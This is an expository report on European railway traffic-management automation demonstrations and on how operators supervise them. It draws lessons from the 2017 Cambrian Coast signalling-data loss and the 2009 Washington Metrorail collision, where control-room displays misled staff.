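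In a single-track demonstration by the Swedish research institute RISE and Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration, software put its proposals directly into the plan. The demonstration was one of 26 presented in May 2026 and described in FP1 MOTIONAL's *Real Time Intelligence* (2026), which comes from a Europe's Rail project. The software estimates running times, works out small changes to where trains meet and shows the controller the proposed plan in the traffic management system. Other software uses the current plan to calculate when and how fast each train should pass certain points, and the driver receives speed advice. A controller used the software in real time with passenger trains on a line in southern Sweden.

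RISE and Trafikverket found the proposed plan intuitive to handle and added that software could take over this step too. That would spare controllers many tedious changes of a minute or less. But the rule that automation never alters the plan would no longer hold, and controllers would again have to watch for changes they hadn't made. As a compromise, the software could adjust times within a limit the controller has set, but ask before changing the order of trains or where they meet.

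A proposal can also be too large for a controller to check. A German demonstration by Hacon, a Siemens company, used the line from Narvik to the Swedish border. When one train's departure slipped by 50 minutes, the software calculated a new plan for every train over the following two hours. This takes it at most 20 seconds, even with heavy traffic. No one could check two hours of new times in a few minutes, so the controller would need to see only the differences that matter, such as a change in where two trains meet, and not shifts of a few seconds.

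### What the European designs let the operator control

Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano (2025), in *D48.1 Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies*, have the most ambitious aim in Europe's Rail. They start from automatic route setting and propose to automate both the movement of points and the decisions behind it, for a railway where trains run without staff on board. They expect this to relieve dispatchers and signallers. Their conceptual study derives use cases from three real accidents, specifies functions and an architecture, and plans an evaluation on paper followed by a laboratory demonstration. Only a test with operators could show whether they can do the tasks a specification assigns them.

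The 2026 demonstrations are more advanced because they used working software that showed people conflicts and solutions. Most ran in simulators or laboratories, often with data from a real line.

| Demonstration | What the operator sees | What the operator can do | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ÖBB, Austria | A pin on the map for each conflict, details and a countdown | Intervene, compare solutions, select one and confirm it | Simulation |
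| Mermec, Italy | Conflicts and possible solutions | Approve a solution and choose the strategy for ranking them | Evaluation by the Italian infrastructure manager |
| Indra, with Estonian data | Forecast conflicts, which decrease as the software works | Switch automatic resolution on when needed | Virtual laboratory |
| Enyse, Spain | Solutions ranked by delay | Validate a solution | Testing continues for depots and terminal stations |
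| RISE and Trafikverket, Sweden | A proposed plan in the traffic management system | Update the plan | Real trains on one section of line |

ÖBB's countdown shows how long the dispatcher has before the software resolves the conflict by itself. It is close to the addition that seemed most useful for ARS. The right length would be hard to choose, because 20 seconds would barely give the dispatcher time to find the trains, and after five minutes the software could be acting on an old forecast.

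If the dispatcher does nothing while the countdown runs, the software resolves the conflict automatically. In manual mode the automation pauses, and the conflict stays open until the dispatcher selects and confirms a solution. A dispatcher who opens a conflict out of curiosity and then answers the telephone could therefore leave it unresolved. The pin should look different once the countdown has stopped, and perhaps a prompt should appear after a while offering to resume the automation.

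ÖBB describes the dispatcher's new role as "passive supervision", which would let one person supervise a larger network. Its software solved test cases with up to 79 trains in under ten seconds, against a limit of 120 seconds. This result concerns only the algorithm, and nobody has shown that a passive supervisor would notice a rare bad solution, such as one that sends a train to a closed platform.

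Mermec and Indra switch between human and automatic control at different moments. In Mermec's semi-automatic mode, the operator approves each solution and the software takes over only in an emergency. With Indra, the dispatcher manages ordinary traffic, and automatic resolution can be switched on when conflicts become frequent. Once traffic is stable again, control returns to the dispatcher, who has more ways to resolve a conflict than the software.

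Both arrangements offer help when people are busiest, but the dispatcher then comes back to a railway that software has rearranged. After half an hour of automatic resolution, trains may be waiting in unexpected places for reasons that no longer apply. A list of the changes still in force, with the temporary ones marked, would help.

Enyse's system uses two large language models. One proposes solutions and the other, called the critic, challenges them, and the controller then validates the result. It might be worth showing the controller the critic's objections too, since a single recommendation leaves out the points against it. However, the objections would be useful only if they were true, and a language model can produce a convincing objection to a good plan.

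SNCF and Gustave Eiffel University tested an optimiser without a human operator on simulated traffic, including three hours at Saint-Lazare station in Paris, which has 27 platforms and about 100 trains an hour. Average delay was 50 to 60% lower than if the trains had followed the original plan. Dispatchers change the plan when trains are late, so the improvement over a human dispatcher could be much smaller.

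### How the demonstrations measured the effect on people

Indra concludes that its tool reduces dispatchers' workload, but it reports only that the software removed conflicts and gives no workload measurements. The evaluation of Mermec's system went a little further by including feedback from the Italian infrastructure manager's staff, who rated the workflow as intuitive and accepted automatic resolution. These responses do not show that staff would reject a bad solution.

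Trafikverket and the Swedish transport research institute VTI measured workload for a tool that helps dispatchers manage orders when infrastructure fails. Four dispatchers each worked through two scenarios of two hours, one with the tool and one without. They rated their workload on a nine-point scale, experts assessed them, and the researchers recorded their heart rate. With the tool, workload in managing orders fell and performance improved. However, the sample was small, and the heart-rate monitor gave unrealistic readings, so the result depends largely on ratings.

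The higher workload in the Dutch simulation of automatic driving, described earlier, is the least favourable result among the FP1 MOTIONAL demonstrations. It is also one of the most useful, because ProRail can still change the procedures and software that led to it before any train runs this way.

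## Accidents in which the control-room display misled operators

Dispatchers usually judge a recommendation by checking it against the trains on their screen. Official investigators have examined two cases in which the screen was wrong. A 2017 incident in Wales hurt nobody, and a 2009 collision in Washington killed nine people.

### Seven missing speed restrictions in Wales

The Cambrian lines have no lineside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which appear on a screen in the cab. Signallers at Machynlleth enter temporary speed restrictions at a separate terminal, and a server passes them to the radio block centre. Seven restrictions were in place in October 2017, all meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

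Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) describes the events in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre detected a conflict over a train's permission to proceed and restarted itself as a precaution. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each one erased the temporary restrictions from the centre's memory. The server should then have sent them again, but this time it did not.

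Before trains could run, signallers had to compare the restrictions on the terminal with a printed list, then click a button to unlock the radio block centre. The terminal showed all seven restrictions with green flags, which indicated that the radio block centre held the correct data. The unlock button was also active, although the software should have disabled it. The signallers followed their usual process, and service resumed at about 23:19.

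Three trains crossed the affected line the next morning without their drivers reporting a problem. At about 10:02, the fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with the cab display. Drivers also receive the restrictions in a weekly notice, which did not depend on the failed software. While staff looked for the fault, the terminal still showed green flags, although a test train received no restrictions.

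### A check that relied on the same software

Three parts of the server's software, called threads, handled the restrictions. One communicated with the terminal and another with the radio block centre. The third, the Operation thread, passed data between them and compared the signallers' entries with the restrictions in the radio block centre. This thread had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. RAIB could not confirm the cause because staff had deleted the database while restoring service.

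Without the Operation thread, the server did not send the restrictions, and the terminal kept displaying data from before the restart. The thread sent the terminal new data only when something changed, so a lack of messages could mean either that nothing had changed or that the thread had stopped. The other two threads exchanged test messages with the terminal and the radio block centre every half-second. These messages confirmed that the connections worked, but nothing monitored the Operation thread between them.

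Showing the age of the data would have helped only if the terminal showed how long ago the radio block centre had last confirmed each restriction. Some restrictions dated from 2014, so the time since the last change would have been years even when the system was working. The terminal would also have had to run the clock itself, because a clock in the Operation thread would have stopped when the thread did. In the sequence RAIB sets out in its appendix, the thread stops before the restart, while trains are still receiving the right speeds, so the display could have warned signallers before anything dangerous happened.

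There were two other signs of the fault. After a normal restart, the green flags return one by one, but with the Operation thread stopped they all return together. Signallers were not required to watch the flags return, and RAIB found no evidence that they noticed anything unusual. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room, where nobody normally works. Neither the training nor the manual explained it.

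The signallers' check was part of the safety design. The system had to meet safety integrity level 4, the highest of four, but the server's design met only level 2. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the visual check to make up the difference. Let p be the probability that the restrictions fail to load, and m the probability that a signaller overlooks a missing restriction on a correct display. If the display works independently of the loading, trains run without the restrictions with probability

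p × m

Suppose, with invented values, that restrictions fail to load in 1 of every 1,000 restarts (p) and that a signaller misses such a failure 1 time in 100 (m). If the two are independent, the failure goes unnoticed in one restart in 100,000. If the fault that stops the loading also leaves the old restrictions on the screen, the probability is p, or one restart in 1,000. More careful signallers would reduce m, but that would make no difference in the second case, and neither would a second signaller looking at the same terminal.

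By the time of RAIB's report, staff were using a separate data logger to check the restrictions after each restart, and verifying daily that the system was transmitting them to trains. RAIB also recommended a technical solution that would not depend on these procedures. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) reports that the regulator, ORR, has since closed that recommendation.

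### A train disappears from the screen in Washington

At about 16:58 on 22 June 2009, Metrorail train 112 hit the back of train 214, which had stopped near Fort Totten station. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) attributes the collision partly to a faulty track circuit. The fault made an occupied section of track appear empty, whereas most track circuit faults make an empty section appear occupied. Normally, a train's wheels divert an electrical signal in the rails away from a receiver, but electronic equipment beside the line produced a stray signal that the receiver registered as the real one.

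The automatic train control system sent speed commands only to trains it detected, and it did not detect train 214. The train's equipment treated the missing command as 0 mph, and the train stopped. Train 112, following behind, received a command to travel at 55 mph. Its operator applied the emergency brake, but she could not see train 214 in time to stop.

Controllers could see the trains on a diagram in which occupied track circuits appeared in red and empty ones in grey. NTSB reconstructed the last minute of that display:

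| Time | On the track | On the controllers' screen |
|---|---|---|
| 16:57:02 | Train 214 is reaching the faulty circuit, with train 112 behind | Both trains |
| 16:57:19 | Train 214 is standing in the faulty circuit, and train 112 is receiving a 55 mph command | Train 214 one circuit too far back, with a white symbol for a detection fault; the faulty circuit appears normal and empty |
| 16:57:39 | Train 214 is still there, with train 112 approaching | No train 214; train 112 two circuits ahead of its true position |
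| 16:58:10 | The trains have collided | Train 112 alone, and a line showing that the power is off |

The software used groups of occupied circuits to locate trains. Faulty circuits produced false trains, known as "ghosts", and the software removed more than 1,000 a week. One rule deleted a train without raising an alarm if all its circuits had shown as empty for 30 seconds. Rules of this kind also removed the label for train 214.

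A safer display could have kept showing Train 214 at its last confirmed position and marked that position as uncertain. The train had a number and a destination, and it had left Takoma but not reached Fort Totten. If the software had used that information, it could have treated the train's disappearance as a conflict in the data and alerted the controllers.

### Eight thousand alarms a week

Each week, the control centre's software issued about 5,000 alarms for circuits that apparently showed an empty section as occupied, and about 3,000 for circuits that apparently showed an occupied section as empty. That averages one alarm every 76 seconds across the network, though each console displayed only the alarms for its own area.

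The transit authority classed both kinds of alarm as minor because flickering circuits set off so many of them. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. The NTSB writes that the number of alarms would have thoroughly desensitised controllers, and that it was unclear how they should have responded anyway.

A circuit that wrongly shows a train usually delays other trains, but one that fails to show a train can lead to a collision. The faulty circuit at Fort Totten had missed almost every train for five days. A list that grouped alarms by circuit and counted consecutive missed trains could have made it stand out. If an ordinary flickering circuit missed one train in ten at random, it would miss all five trains in a given run only once in 100,000 times.

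The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know about the coming collision or warn either operator. Train 214 disappeared from the screen about half a minute before the impact. In that time, a controller would have had to notice that it was missing, work out why and contact train 112 by radio. A better alarm would have been much more likely to prevent the collision by alerting controllers in the five days before it than in that last half minute.

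### An earlier warning at Rosslyn

Almost the same failure had occurred on the same network in June 2005. Automatic routing at Rosslyn had broken down, so the control centre had to route trains by hand. A controller sent one train the wrong way, and others queued behind it. The misrouting should only have caused delays, but trains stopped in a track circuit that failed to detect them, so the trains behind received commands to keep moving. Two train operators saw the train ahead and braked, stopping about 50 and 20 feet short by their own estimates.

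An engineer heard about the incident an hour and a half later, only because he overheard someone discussing it. Engineers then developed software that searched recorded data for circuits that had lost a train. If a train moves from circuit 1 to circuit 2, the software reports a problem when

(time circuit 1 becomes empty) − (time circuit 2 becomes occupied) < 3 seconds

Even a short train needs longer than that to clear circuit 1, so the circuit must have stopped detecting the train too early. According to the records, the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988, the earliest year with data.

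The engineers recommended running this check once a month, but a manager later found no records that anyone had. Even if it had been run every month, the check would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days before the Fort Totten collision. The NTSB recommended checking the data continuously, with alerts that lead to stopping or slowing trains. The transit authority replied that it first had to reduce false alarms.

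### How much the displays contributed

| | Cambrian lines | Fort Totten |
|---|---|---|
| True state | Radio block centre has no temporary restrictions | Train 214 is standing in the faulty circuit |
| Data received | No update after the restart | The circuit reports that it is empty |
| Display | Seven green flags and an active unlock button | Train 214 disappears |
| Operator's action | Signallers allow trains to run | Controllers give no warning |
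| Missing cue | Time of the last confirmation from the radio block centre | Conflict between the train's recent movement and the circuit's report |

The display played a larger part in the Welsh incident. RAIB lists the lack of any indication to the signallers as a causal factor, and with a correct display they would probably have kept trains waiting. But the main engineering weaknesses were the single thread and the memory that lost its contents in a restart. A French high-speed line with similar equipment had switched to permanent memory. Ansaldo STS could have adopted this safer design in Wales but thought it unnecessary because signallers checked the screen.

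There were organisational causes too. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain developed the software from them. The requirements did not state that the display needed a separate data path, and reviews by Network Rail and an independent assessor missed the omission.

NTSB names the track circuit equipment and the transit authority's failure to adopt an improved test, which the authority had developed after Rosslyn, among the probable causes and contributing factors at Fort Totten. It does not name the display. The improved test covered the middle of the circuit, where the faulty circuit failed to detect a simulated train after the collision. None of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about the test. A crew replaced a component five days before the collision. The control centre then opened a work order for the flickering circuit, but nobody acted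 on it.

Investigators examined these cases because something went wrong, so the cases do not give a reliable failure rate. At 10 to 12 restarts a year since 2011, the Cambrian system would have restarted about 70 times before the incident. One known failure in 70 restarts gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 2,800 to one in 13.

Neither case involved a learning agent or software that recommended the order of trains. But if such software had used Metrorail's track data, it could have planned as though train 214 did not exist. Its recommendation would have matched the track diagram, and a dispatcher might have mistaken that match for independent confirmation of the diagram.

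### Requirements for showing uncertain information

A display should distinguish a command from confirmation that the receiving system has carried it out. For a speed restriction, the display could show separately whether the signaller has entered it, whether the radio block centre holds it, and whether trains have received it. The green flags showed only that the radio block centre held the restriction. A command to hold a train needs the same distinction, because the software may have received it while the train is still moving.

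Old or missing data should also look different from current data. The display could keep the last known value but turn it grey when confirmations stop, and designers would have to choose how long to wait before it does. If confirmations arrive every half-second and 1% go missing at random, turning the value grey after three missing in a row would cause a false warning about once every six days. Waiting for four would reduce that to about once every 19 months and delay a real warning by only another half-second. Real messages often go missing in groups, so engineers would need to measure the pattern on their own network.

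Displays should rank alarms by their possible consequences, and any alarm that could mean a train is undetected should stay on the screen until someone has recorded a response. Ranking alone would not have been enough at Metrorail, where the 3,000 weekly alarms about undetected trains would still have averaged one every three and a half minutes. About 100 of the network's 3,000 track circuits caused most alarms of both kinds, so repairing those circuits would probably have helped controllers more than any new screen.
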